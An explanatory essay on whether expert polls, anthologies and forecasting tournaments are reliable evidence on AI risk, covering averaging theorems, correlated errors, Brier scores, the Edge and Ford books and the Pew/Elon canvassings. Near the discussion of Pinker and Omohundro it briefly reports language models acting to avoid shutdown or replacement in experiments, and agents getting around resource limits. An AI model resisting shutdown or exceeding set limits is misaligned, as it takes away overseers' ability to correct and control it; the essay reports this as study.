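# Do Expert Anthologies, Surveys and Forecasting Tournaments Track the Truth About AI Risk?

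## What it takes for a poll of experts to track the truth

Polls of experts are among the main evidence people cite when they argue about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Most of the attention goes to existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Estimates depend heavily on who gives them. The median estimate for this century is well under 1% among superforecasters (people with some of the most accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 25% among leading figures in the field that works on preventing such a disaster. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in a 2023 survey whose question set no date, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

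These figures cannot all be close to the truth, so some of these groups must be badly wrong. A poll tracks the truth if its answers would have been different if the facts had been different, and if they are right more often than a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. A group that would say 5% whether advanced AI is harmless or deadly is not tracking the truth.

Expert opinion on AI comes mainly from anthologies, surveys and forecasting tournaments. An anthology is a collection of essays or interviews in which invited people respond to one question. The editor picks the contributors, often for their general reputation, and they answer however they like. Few of them give probabilities and nobody scores their predictions, so anthologies are more useful for arguments than for forecasts.

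A survey asks many people the same questions and reports medians or percentages. An expert survey goes to everyone who meets a stated criterion, such as having published at certain AI conferences. In a canvassing, the organisers choose which experts receive the questionnaire, and the percentages describe only those who reply. In both, respondents usually gain nothing by being right.

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events that the organisers have defined precisely enough for anyone to tell later whether they happened. The organisers then score the forecasts against the outcomes. Of these formats, only tournaments have a built-in check on accuracy, but forecasts cannot be scored until the outcome is known, which could take decades for a question about the year 2100.

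### Why averaging can work

The case for asking many people instead of one usually starts with *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907), which examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox after slaughter and dressing. Butchers, farmers and people with no special knowledge made the guesses at a livestock show in Plymouth. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, which was also the ox's dressed weight according to a letter from the organiser in Galton's papers, cited in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014).

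An identity in algebra explains how a crowd of mediocre guessers can do this. Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 60, and the truth is 40. Their average is 30, so its squared error is 100. The individual errors are 30, 20 and 20, and their squares average 566.7. The guesses are 20, 10 and 30 away from their own average, and the squares of those distances average 466.7, which is the variance. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 566.7 − 466.7 = 100, the squared error of the average. The variance measures how much error cancels when the two low guesses are averaged with the high one. For the ox, Page's figures are 2,956.0 − 2,955.4 = 0.6. A typical guesser missed by about 54 lb, and averaging cancelled nearly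 all of that error.

Variance is never negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the respondents' mean squared error. But most respondents can still beat the average. If the guesses are still 10, 20 and 60 but the truth is 10, the average is off by 20, and two of the three people do better. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) makes the general point that the identity does not imply that a crowd is better than most of its members. The variance is still 466.7, because it depends only on the guesses. Wide disagreement in a poll on AI risk therefore doesn't count for or against its average, since the same spread is compatible with a very good average and a terrible one.

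The identity also compares the average with a respondent picked at random. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against treating the identity as a reason to defer to the majority. When there is good reason to think one respondent is better informed than the rest, the identity is no reason to prefer the average to that respondent's estimate.

A similar result holds for yes-or-no questions. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, applies when each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of picking the right answer and members are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time and a majority of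 101 about 98%.

### Why averaging can fail

Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) therefore limits the uncontroversial case for averaging to judgments that are largely unbiased and independent. Public argument clearly influences opinion about AI, whereas Galton thought his competitors' judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like".

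Dependence has a price that one can calculate. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two respondents: at r = 0 one person's error gives no clue to another's, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same error. If each answer has variance v, the average of n answers has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent answers would give v/n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets the two equal and solves for the number of independent respondents who would produce an equally steady average:

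effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents. With r = 0.1 the denominator is 1 + 277.7 = 278.7, and the effective number is about 10. However large n grows, the effective number never passes 1/r. This table gives it for polls of three sizes:

| Respondents | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
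| 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

At r = 0.1, going from a hundred respondents to nearly three thousand adds the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. Only 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers answered the version of the extinction question that produced the 5% median, but by this measure answers from the rest would have added almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler had already found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can add "tend to be remarkably low".

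Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression for combining experts' probabilities and gives an example that shows how much independence matters. Two slightly overconfident experts put the probability of an event at 70% and 80%, and before hearing from them one would have said 50%. If the experts are highly correlated (r = 0.95), the best combined forecast is 76%, between their two estimates. If they are independent, each opinion is separate evidence, and the best combined forecast is 88%, higher than either expert's own.

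Nobody knows r for opinions about AI catastrophe, because measuring it requires comparing experts' errors, which can't be calculated until the outcomes are known. The 0.1 above is only an illustration, and the true figure could be several times larger or smaller. In a different setting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different AI language models. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Human experts' errors are presumably less correlated than that, though how much less is a guess.

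The formula describes scatter around a group's central tendency. It does not cover a bias that everyone shares, which remains however large n is. If every competitor at Plymouth had forgotten that a dressed ox has lost its hide, the average would have been too high by about the weight of a hide, whether 787 people guessed or 787,000. Page writes the expected squared error of an average as the sum of three terms: the squared bias, the variance divided by n, and the covariance multiplied by (n − 1)/n. Adding people shrinks the variance term but not the other two. In a poll on AI, the bias might be a bad argument that the whole field accepts, or a danger that none of its members has thought of.

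Collecting answers privately is not enough to make them independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but voters who have never met can still share evidence, concepts and methods that push their answers the same way. Two AI researchers on different continents may well have learned from the same textbooks and read the same ten papers on risk.

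Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence when the panel's errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying variables, that happened about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. Someone who sees only the 14 matching verdicts cannot tell whether the panel is right.

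Condorcet's other condition, that each person is right more often than not, is no safer to assume. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 2% of the time, so a larger group does worse. The two conditions are also hard to satisfy together. People's judgments may well be independent once we hold fixed the causes they have in common, such as shared evidence. But then each person has to be better than chance on that particular evidence, which may be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. People who are usually right about machine learning may be relying on misleading evidence when they judge a kind of event that has never happened.

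### Scoring a probability

A group's record can show whether it does better than chance, provided that it gave probabilities and somebody checked them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Oracle's Fingerprint reports 0.084 for a community of human forecasters and 0.161 for the best language model it compared with them.

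A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 80% of the things they put at 80% occur. If four of five events occur, a forecaster who gave each of the five an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. One who gave each 95% is overconfident and scores worse, at 0.18. One who gave 100% to the four that occurred and 0% to the fifth is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0. Calibration alone therefore does not show that a forecaster can tell one case from another, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving the base rate every time.

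Page's identity applies directly to the Brier score, which is a squared error. If three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%, and it happens, their scores are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Those average 0.54, while their average forecast of 30% scores 0.49. The identity guarantees that averaging helps when forecasts differ, but the result here is still nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 scored by a forecast of 50%.

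### What a poll can be right about

A track record is evidence of accuracy only on the kind of question that produced it, and polls on AI cover three different kinds: how fast the technology advances, what harm it does, and whether it ends in catastrophe.

Questions about the pace of AI progress are the easiest to settle, because it is usually clear whether a system has reached a given test score by a given date, and the answer often comes within a year or two. Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of AI forecasts comes from such questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, asked participants 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 had known outcomes when it first checked the results, and that the AI questions among them concerned test scores and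 other indicators of progress.

Forecasts of harm are harder to score. One of the institute's questions in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The threshold is clear, but someone will have to decide whether AI drove the event. Another question is how much the FBI will report in cybercrime losses. The FBI publishes those figures regularly but doesn't separate the losses that AI caused from the rest. A forecaster can also be right about the pace of AI progress and wrong about harm, because harm depends on how people use the technology and how well institutions defend against it.

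Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on how catastrophe is defined. The institute counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In mid-2026 its median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Some of that gap may be real disagreement between the experts, but much of it probably comes from what "catastrophic" means in each study.

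No forecast of an AI catastrophe on the institute's scale has yet come true, and when a date passes without one, we learn little about which forecasters were more accurate. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If the century ends safely, a person who said 5% will score 0.0025 on the question and a person who said 0.1% will score 0.000001, and both scores will look excellent. The 5% forecast would look doubtful by the usual one-in-twenty standard only after about sixty safe centuries, each carrying the same risk.

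## Essays by eminent thinkers: the Edge question of 2015 and two later books

The best-known anthology about machine intelligence is Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), which gathers 186 responses, about 131,500 words in all. Edge was an online salon for scientists, writers and artists, run by John Brockman, a literary agent who specialises in science books. Each January he put one question to his contributors, and a book of their answers followed, with the 2015 question serving as this anthology's title.

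Brockman drew on his own circle. Sheizaf Rafaeli, an internet researcher who wrote one of the essays, described many of the respondents as Brockman's close friends. The psychologist Alison Gopnik mentioned in a column about the project that Brockman was her agent. Edge's list of contributors includes the physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Wilczek, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, several New York Times journalists, an archaeologist, a playwright and the musician Brian Eno.

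People who worked in computing were a minority of the contributors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong, searched the collection for argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Its *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* lists 32, about one in six of the essays in the collection. MIRI's own advisers and staff wrote four of them.

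Brockman's prompt to contributors raised the danger of AI. It quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea of superintelligence, and linked both to *Our Final Hour*, a book by the astronomer Martin Rees. Bostrom and Rees also contributed essays. Many contributors discussed runaway machines, often to dismiss them, but we can't tell how many would have done so if Brockman hadn't raised the subject.

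The contributors at least wrote without seeing one another's responses, according to Omohundro (2015) in *Edge Essay*. So they could not have copied one another, but they may still have had friends and reading in common, which a later section discusses. In his essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell credits Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, both also contributors, with explaining the problem he describes.

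### What the essays committed their authors to

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many contributors thought AI was dangerous or that human-level AI was close. MIRI's list comes closest, but it sorts authors by profession, not opinion. The essays below are a sample weighted towards those with checkable claims, so they can't show how common any view was among the 186 contributors.

The clearest forecast came from the physicist Aguirre (2015), who in *The Odds On AI* gave general-purpose AI about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and about 10% within thirty. He multiplied the chance that his own argument was wrong by the sort of probability that AI experts gave, so his figures are partly a discounted version of theirs. For example, if he thought his argument had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and experts said 10%, the result would be 1%.

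Aguirre's ten-year forecast came due in January 2025. Most people would say that general-purpose AI had not arrived by then, in which case his forecast earns a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. But he defined it as AI that can form abstract concepts from experience, reason and plan with them, and act on the results. Someone impressed by the language models of 2024 could argue that they met that description, which would make the score 0.98, almost the worst possible. So even the rare essay that gives numerical forecasts needs someone to judge the outcome. His thirty-year forecast stays open until 2045.

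Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (2015), who founded the AI company DeepMind and had recently joined Google, were more cautious about their field than might have been expected. They wrote that human-level AI was not just around the corner and would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plentiful computing power. They were right that it was not imminent, at least by the usual reckoning. A generation is perhaps twenty to thirty years, so the rest of their forecast falls due between 2035 and 2045, and it could now prove wrong if human-level AI arrives sooner.

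In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) joked that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been", meaning that forecasters' answers do not depend on the facts. He himself predicted that progress would stay "hype-defyingly slow" and that we would probably never see the sustained technological and economic motivation needed to build a machine that matches and exceeds the human mind.

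Both claims have aged badly. Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and several name human-level AI or something beyond it as their goal. Pinker reasoned that a system could pay for itself without duplicating a human being, just as the car did not duplicate the horse. That is true, and companies do earn money from systems that lack most human traits, but they want general systems too. He also expected humans to be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage", but AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors.

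In a three-sentence essay, Freeman Dyson wrote that he did not believe thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future, and that if he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts on the question were irrelevant. His prediction can't be scored because he defined neither "think" nor "foreseeable". In Perlego's *What to Think About Machines That Think*, one contributor to the printed book predicted that AI will not become self-aware in 1,000 years. That prediction could be scored in 3015, but only if there is a test for self-awareness by then.

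Kai Krause, a software pioneer, came closer to a proper forecast. In the extract that MIRI published, he expected exaflop computing (a billion billion calculations a second), very high-resolution virtual reality and personal databases of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) within "a couple of decades". A supercomputer passed the exaflop mark in 2022, well ahead of his deadline. If he meant that ordinary people would own such machines, as the other items on his list suggest, the forecast could still come true by about 2035. He also called the idea of a single large machine overtaking humanity "laughable", without giving a probability.

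#### Claims about what machines could not do

Some of the collection's most specific statements concerned the limits of the technology of the day, and its most detailed sceptic was the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, discussed a program that could correctly label a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy. He wrote that the program had no information about where in the picture the baby was or how a baby's eyes and feet relate to each other in space. A jumbled collage of body parts could fool it, he argued, and it was useless for guiding a robot to pick the baby up.

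Brooks described the programs of 2014 accurately and acknowledged that nobody knew how long the missing pieces would take. Software that outlines each object in a picture became common within a few years, and current models can generally recognise a collage as a collage. But no robot on sale can be trusted to feed a baby unsupervised. His broader prediction was that people were grossly overestimating what machines would do "in the next few decades". After one decade, that looks wrong for writing, programming and mathematics but defensible for housework.

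In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers* (Kosko, 2015), Bart Kosko, an engineer at the University of Southern California, made a forecast that has largely held up. He pointed out that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was decades old and that the recent gains had come from faster computers. He bet that tomorrow's machines would also run old algorithms on faster computers. Backpropagation still trains the leading models, and computing power drove much of the progress. He missed the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that today's language models use.

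Kosko thought that because the algorithms consist mostly of additions and multiplications, they would merely get better at recognising richer patterns and were not likely to wake up and take over the world. That inference is weak, because machines made of additions and multiplications now write software and prove theorems. If that counts as pattern recognition, then calling a machine a pattern recogniser doesn't tell us what it can't do. Brooks, another specialist, disagreed with Kosko about why the technology had improved. He held that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, also relied on "new scientific innovations".

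Seth Lloyd, a physicist and engineer at MIT, called deep learning informationally broad but "conceptually shallow". In the passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that computers could now tell us what our own neural networks knew all along. That was a fair remark about reading handwritten digits, but it was not a lasting limit, since AI systems have predicted the shapes of proteins that no one had worked out and produced proofs that no mathematician had found.

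#### Claims about control and consequences

Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, is the most useful of these essays to reread in 2026, because it breaks one worry into parts that people can check separately. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI designs better AI. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argued that it could not happen by accident and would need a system that repeated four steps:

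1. carry out experiments on the world, so that its knowledge can grow beyond what humans already know;
2. discover simplifying structures that make otherwise intractable problems solvable;
3. design and build new computing mechanisms and algorithms that use those discoveries;
4. give the new mechanisms autonomy and resources, so that they can go through the same steps themselves.

He thought only the fourth step was dangerous, and he knew of no system that had done it. He added that people at the time used almost no AI systems even for the third step.

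That last remark is out of date, since designing algorithms and running AI experiments has become ordinary work for AI systems. The fourth step has partly happened, since developers routinely let AI agents start other agents and give them computing time, within limits that humans set. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the whole cycle has not run without a human in it. Dietterich proposed limiting the resources that a system can pass on, which he called easy in practice because engineers do it every day. Developers have since reported agents that got around restrictions, so "easy" was too strong, though most such limits do hold.

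Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, worried more about jobs. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, Norvig (2015) argued that the difficulties with AI are mostly those of any complex system, and that the most serious concern was that it might displace workers much faster than earlier technological revolutions had. He gave no date. Machine autonomy has since increased, as he thought it might soon. Mass unemployment has not followed so far, and economists disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated.

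Russell warned that if machines become more capable than humans and pursue goals that do not match ours, the result could be "species-ending". That condition hasn't been met. He concluded that research on aligning machines' values with human ones was well worth pursuing, and all the leading AI companies now do it. This makes him influential, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

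Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, does give a dated forecast, taken from the consultancy McKinsey, that AI and robotics would create more than $50 trillion of economic value by 2025. Omohundro did not say whether this was an annual sum or a running total, or how to measure it. An annual sum of that size would be over two-fifths of the world economy, which is plainly wrong. If it was a running total, nobody can tell whether it was right.

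So the statements that can be scored concern the pace of progress and the abilities of machines. The contributors described the risk of catastrophe in words, without giving probabilities. Brooks thought fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded", while Aguirre was "deeply pessimistic" about what would happen by default. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman told Edge that he would bet "long odds" against AI being what ends our species. Long odds could mean ten thousand to one, or twenty to one, which is a chance of about 5%, the AI researchers' median in 2023. Bostrom, by contrast, told Edge that we had little information about how far off machines that think better than us were, so we should spread our probability broadly over possible dates.

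### Two books, two pictures of the field

Two more books of eminent thinkers' views on AI came out within a few months of each other. The futurist Martin Ford interviewed 23 people for the first, and Brockman commissioned 25 essays for the second. Only Brooks, Russell and the computer scientist Judea Pearl are in both, as Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, although its headline counts each of them twice.

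For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) sought to interview the most prominent AI research scientists and entrepreneurs. He admitted that any such list is subjective, but was confident that most people with a deep knowledge of the field would name a similar one. He spoke to nearly all of them for an hour or more between February and August 2018, and let them revise and expand the transcripts. He asked everyone about jobs, the path to human-level AI, and risks.

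The people Ford found are much closer to the technology than most of Edge's contributors. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who kept working on neural networks through the decades when most researchers had given up on them. Only five of Ford's 23 contributed to the 2015 Edge collection, and none of these three did. Brockman opened with Hawking's warning, whereas Ford's introduction puts Hawking among the prominent public figures who had commented on AI without being "actual AI experts".

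Ford's list is also slanted. Seven of the 23 interviewees had worked for Google or its parent company, and 19 worked in the United States. He also made an exception to his rule by interviewing Bostrom, a philosopher known for his book on superintelligence, to give the fear of losing control of AI "adequate and balanced coverage". That was a sensible editorial choice, but it means that the share of worried people in the book depends on Ford's idea of balance.

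Brockman's second book, *Possible Minds* (2019), has fewer contributors from a wider range of occupations. The 25 include several physicists, a geneticist, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, an art historian, a curator, the psychologists Pinker and Gopnik, and a handful of AI researchers. Sixteen of them had already answered the Edge question of 2015, so a reader who finds the same spread of opinion in both books is, to a large extent, reading the same people twice. In a review of the book, *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, Selinger (2019) remarked that what the contributors had in common was accolades. A later section discusses how much such distinction should count.

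Brockman also set the theme. According to a newspaper review that Edge's *Possible Minds* (2019) reproduces, he asked the essayists to respond to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a 1950 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that was pessimistic about what intelligent machines would bring. Publishers Weekly later praised the authors for agreeing on the major question, what dangers AI might present, but Brockman had given them that question when he commissioned the essays.

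The two books leave very different impressions of how close human-level AI is, since only Ford asked for dates. He wanted from each interviewee the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance that it existed. Five declined, and most of the other 18 would answer only anonymously. Their guesses were:

| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040 | 4 |
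| 2068 to 2098 | 7 |
| 2118 | 3 |
| 2168 to 2200 | 4 |

The 18 answers have a mean of 2099 and a median of about 2093. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and Brooks the latest, 2200, both on the record. Nobody chose a year between 2040 and 2068. Ten of the answers were exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years after the interviews, which suggests that people were picking round numbers more than working out an estimate.

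With so few answers, the average depends heavily on whom Ford interviewed, and he called his list subjective. The mean would have been 2118 without the four most optimistic interviewees and 2076 without the four most pessimistic, a difference of about four decades.

None of the 18 dates has arrived yet, and they will be awkward to score when they do, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens. The outcome at the end of 2029 will therefore not count for or against Kurzweil. The 18 answers together are more informative than any single one. If human-level AI came in 2035, 17 of the 18 people would have put its chance of arriving by then below 50%, an embarrassing result for a group that Ford described as very elite. Progress since 2018 has made the four earliest dates look much more reasonable than they did then.

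Ford noticed that his mean was far later than in most surveys, which clustered between 2040 and 2050, and suggested that some of those surveys might have included people from outside AI research. He seems to imply that leading AI researchers make more accurate forecasts. Larger surveys of published AI researchers have since moved towards the earlier dates, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, according to a table kept by AI Impacts, a group that collects such forecasts.

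Brooks also made a prediction with a nearer deadline. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that he called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines in 2029 to be only as smart as a mouse. On anything involving language, this was wrong well before the deadline. But a mouse can find food, dodge a cat and raise young in a house it has never seen before, and no robot comes near that. Brooks presumably meant that sort of intelligence, in which case he and Kurzweil were forecasting different things under the same name.

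### Reasons to weigh, and how readers used them

One defence of these books is that most of this scoring is irrelevant. Edge's motto, which appears above pieces such as Brooks's *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, is about gathering sophisticated minds to ask each other the questions they are asking themselves. Ford writes that nobody really knows the answers to his questions. Neither editor claimed to be estimating a probability, and Ford called his own collection of dates "very informal". An argument can be good even if its author is a poor forecaster, and readers can check it for themselves.

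This has some merit. Aguirre, for example, pointed out that being 99% confident that AI will turn out well is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Physicists would never have built the Large Hadron Collider, he wrote, if there had been a 1% chance of its making a black hole that consumed the world. They had extremely compelling arguments that it would not. His argument can be judged without accepting his 1% and 10% figures.

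An anthology can show exactly where two people disagree, which a median cannot. Pinker and Omohundro agree that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very intelligent system could have any goal, or almost none. Pinker concludes that fear of AI is misplaced. He argues that the wish to dominate comes from natural selection in humans, so a machine would lack it unless someone built it in. Omohundro concludes that intelligence offers no protection. He argues that a machine could seek power without any wish to dominate, because whatever its goal, it will usually do better by not being switched off, copying itself, and acquiring money and computing power.

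So the crux is whether harmful behaviour needs a harmful motive, or only an ordinary goal and competent planning, and researchers can investigate that. In experiments since 2024, some language models have taken steps to avoid being shut down or replaced while pursuing ordinary tasks, mostly in scenarios that the experimenters had contrived to provoke this behaviour. These results support Omohundro on the mechanism. They don't address Pinker's other argument, that engineers will have time to notice such behaviour and design it out, which depends on how fast AI advances.

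Some readers used the essays as a guide to the arguments about AI. MIRI recommended the collection as a quick tour of common ideas about smarter-than-human AI, but warned that its excerpts did not summarize the full essays. According to MIRI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treated an earlier Edge exchange, "The Myth of AI", as broadly representative of the arguments it had seen against worrying about AI. This use is reasonable, because a dozen essays can cover most of the arguments on one side even if their authors are an unusual sample of people.

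Others read the essays as a poll. One reviewer of the 2015 book, quoted by Edge (2015), reported that few contributors were as pessimistic as Hawking but "most agree" that people should be thinking through their coexistence with the new machines. That "most" was not based on a count. In *What do psychologists think about machines that think?*, written for a British magazine for psychologists, Rhodes (2015) presented Pinker's joke as a prediction. She reported him as writing that human-level AI "is 15 to 25 years away". Anyone who relied on that summary would have thought that one of the collection's firmest sceptics expected human-level AI between 2030 and 2040.

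Ford's dates got the same treatment, though with more justification, since he had at least collected numbers. The Verge's 2018 report on the survey called them a rare snapshot of elite opinion and said that human-level AI was "a comfortable distance away". The mean of 18 guesses, four of which fell within 22 years, is weak support for that reassurance.

A more careful approach is to cite such material only as evidence that some serious people hold a view. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quoted Russell's Edge essay as evidence that a leading AI researcher took the danger seriously. One essay is enough for that, no matter who else Brockman invited or how he worded the prompt. It would be a mistake to conclude from it that leading researchers in general are worried, because showing that would take a survey.

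Kelsey Piper reviewed both books for Vox in March 2019. In the passages that Mind Matters quotes, she wrote that the experts disagreed on almost everything, including basic definitions. She thought that at best they resembled blind men feeling the same elephant, and at worst they were walking into "a deadly mistake" by not treating their colleagues' very different expectations as a warning sign. Ford's dates support her on timing, because people who had built the technology gave dates as far apart as 2029 and 2200. Knowing how to build it did not tell them when it would match a human being. The disagreement over danger in *Possible Minds* is weaker evidence, because an editor who wants 25 ways of looking at AI will look for people who disagree.

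## The Pew and Elon University canvassings, 2004 to 2026

An anthology does not show how common each opinion is. Since 2004 a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina has tried to find out by asking hundreds of experts at a time to choose between prepared answers about the future of digital technology, and then to write about their choice. The centre, now called Imagining the Digital Future, worked with the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, on 49 reports up to 2023. The 52nd report in the series, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), came out in April 2026.

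The series grew out of a history project. In 2001 Lee Rainie, then at Pew, suggested that Elon collect early predictions about the internet, as Ithiel de Sola Pool had done for the telephone. Janna Anderson, a journalism professor at Elon, and her students collected more than 4,000 from 1990 to 1995. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, this gave the organisers the idea of going back to the experts to ask what they expected next.

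### How a round works

The organisers keep a list of people they regard as experts, chosen because others quote them widely or because they made insightful predictions in earlier rounds. They email these people a link to an online form, and in 2004 and 2026 they also encouraged recipients to pass it on. Respondents pick from a few prepared answers, with no way to give a probability, and then write as much as they like. The organisers publish the percentage who chose each answer, along with many pages of the written answers.

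Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Smith, Anderson and Rainie, 2014) calls its study a canvassing because it is "not a representative, randomized survey". The researchers invited more than 12,000 "experts and members of the interested public", including everyone on the mailing list of Pew's internet project. Asked for their main area of interest, 19% of the 2,551 people who replied called themselves research scientists and 33% chose "other". About half stayed anonymous.

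### The 2026 round on AI and resilience

The latest canvassing ran from 26 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The centre invited more than 4,000 people, including AI executives and critics, academics in fields from neuroscience to law, officials and graduate students. Only 386, fewer than one in ten, answered at least one question, and the others' views are unknown. People with strong feelings about how AI affects human resilience were presumably the most likely to respond.

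The main question was whether AI will play a "significantly larger role" than it does today in shaping daily life and key systems, and if so, how soon. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026) reports that 82% chose ten years or less, 13% ten to twenty years, and 1% some time after the mid-2040s. Another 3% expected only modest change by 2045, 1% expected no significantly larger role, and 1% were not sure. Between 330 and 360 people answered each question, so the 82% is about 280 people.

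Nobody defined "significantly larger", and it is hard to picture a 2036 in which those 280 people would be clearly wrong. Anyone who assumed that recent trends would continue would have picked the same answer. The next question has a similar weakness. It asked how much of human activity AI would "influence, guide or control" by 2036, and 56% said most or nearly all of it. That phrase covers both recommending a song and automatically refusing someone a loan.

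Respondents were divided on how people will feel about it, with 31% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% expecting the opposite and 33% in the middle. Asked how resilient most people will be, 53% said very or somewhat and 45% said a little or not at all.

The questionnaire had no answer option for people who expected AI to cause a catastrophe. Mikhail Samin, who co-founded an AI safety institute in London, wrote that he expected AI's likely impact to be "that people stop existing". The closest answer to the satisfaction question was "mostly dissatisfied". Anderson said in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's press release *New Report* (2026) that the central risk these experts described was not a single catastrophic event. That may be a fair summary of the essays, but the percentages don't show how many respondents agreed with Samin.

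The same press release opens with the claim that the "vast majority" of expert respondents called for leaders to build a coordinated resilience infrastructure. None of the published multiple-choice questions covered this, so the claim rests on the essays. Only a little over 160 of the 386 respondents wrote detailed ones. The essay prompt asked those who expected a much larger role for AI what actions "we must take right now", and people who answer such a prompt will usually name some. Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about using language models, 26% had used one to help them write, which makes the essays slightly less independent of one another.

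Anderson and Rainie's summary misreports some of the results. It says 13% thought the change was 20 to 30 years away, but the option was 10 to 20 years. It also gives 33% for more satisfied and 31% for more dissatisfied, which reverses the order in the full results. These errors are small, but most journalists read the summary and not the results table. The Center Square's news story *Coordinated resilience infrastructure is needed in age of AI* reported that "a survey found 82% believing" in AI's larger role, though it later called the canvassing nonscientific.

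### Two earlier rounds on AI

In the 2014 round, 1,896 people answered whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025; 48% said yes and 52% said no. IOL's *What about humans in a robot future?* (2014) reported as good news that a slight majority of tech experts did not expect robots to displace too many jobs. The Harvard Business Review covered the same result under the headline *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job* (2014), which Robohub reproduced. That article put the number of divided experts at 2,551, but that was the number who had answered any question in the round.

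The deadline has passed, and the 52% look closer to the truth, since far more Americans had jobs in 2025 than in 2014. But the question was about the jobs that AI and robots destroyed and created, which no statistical office counts, and it did not specify a country.

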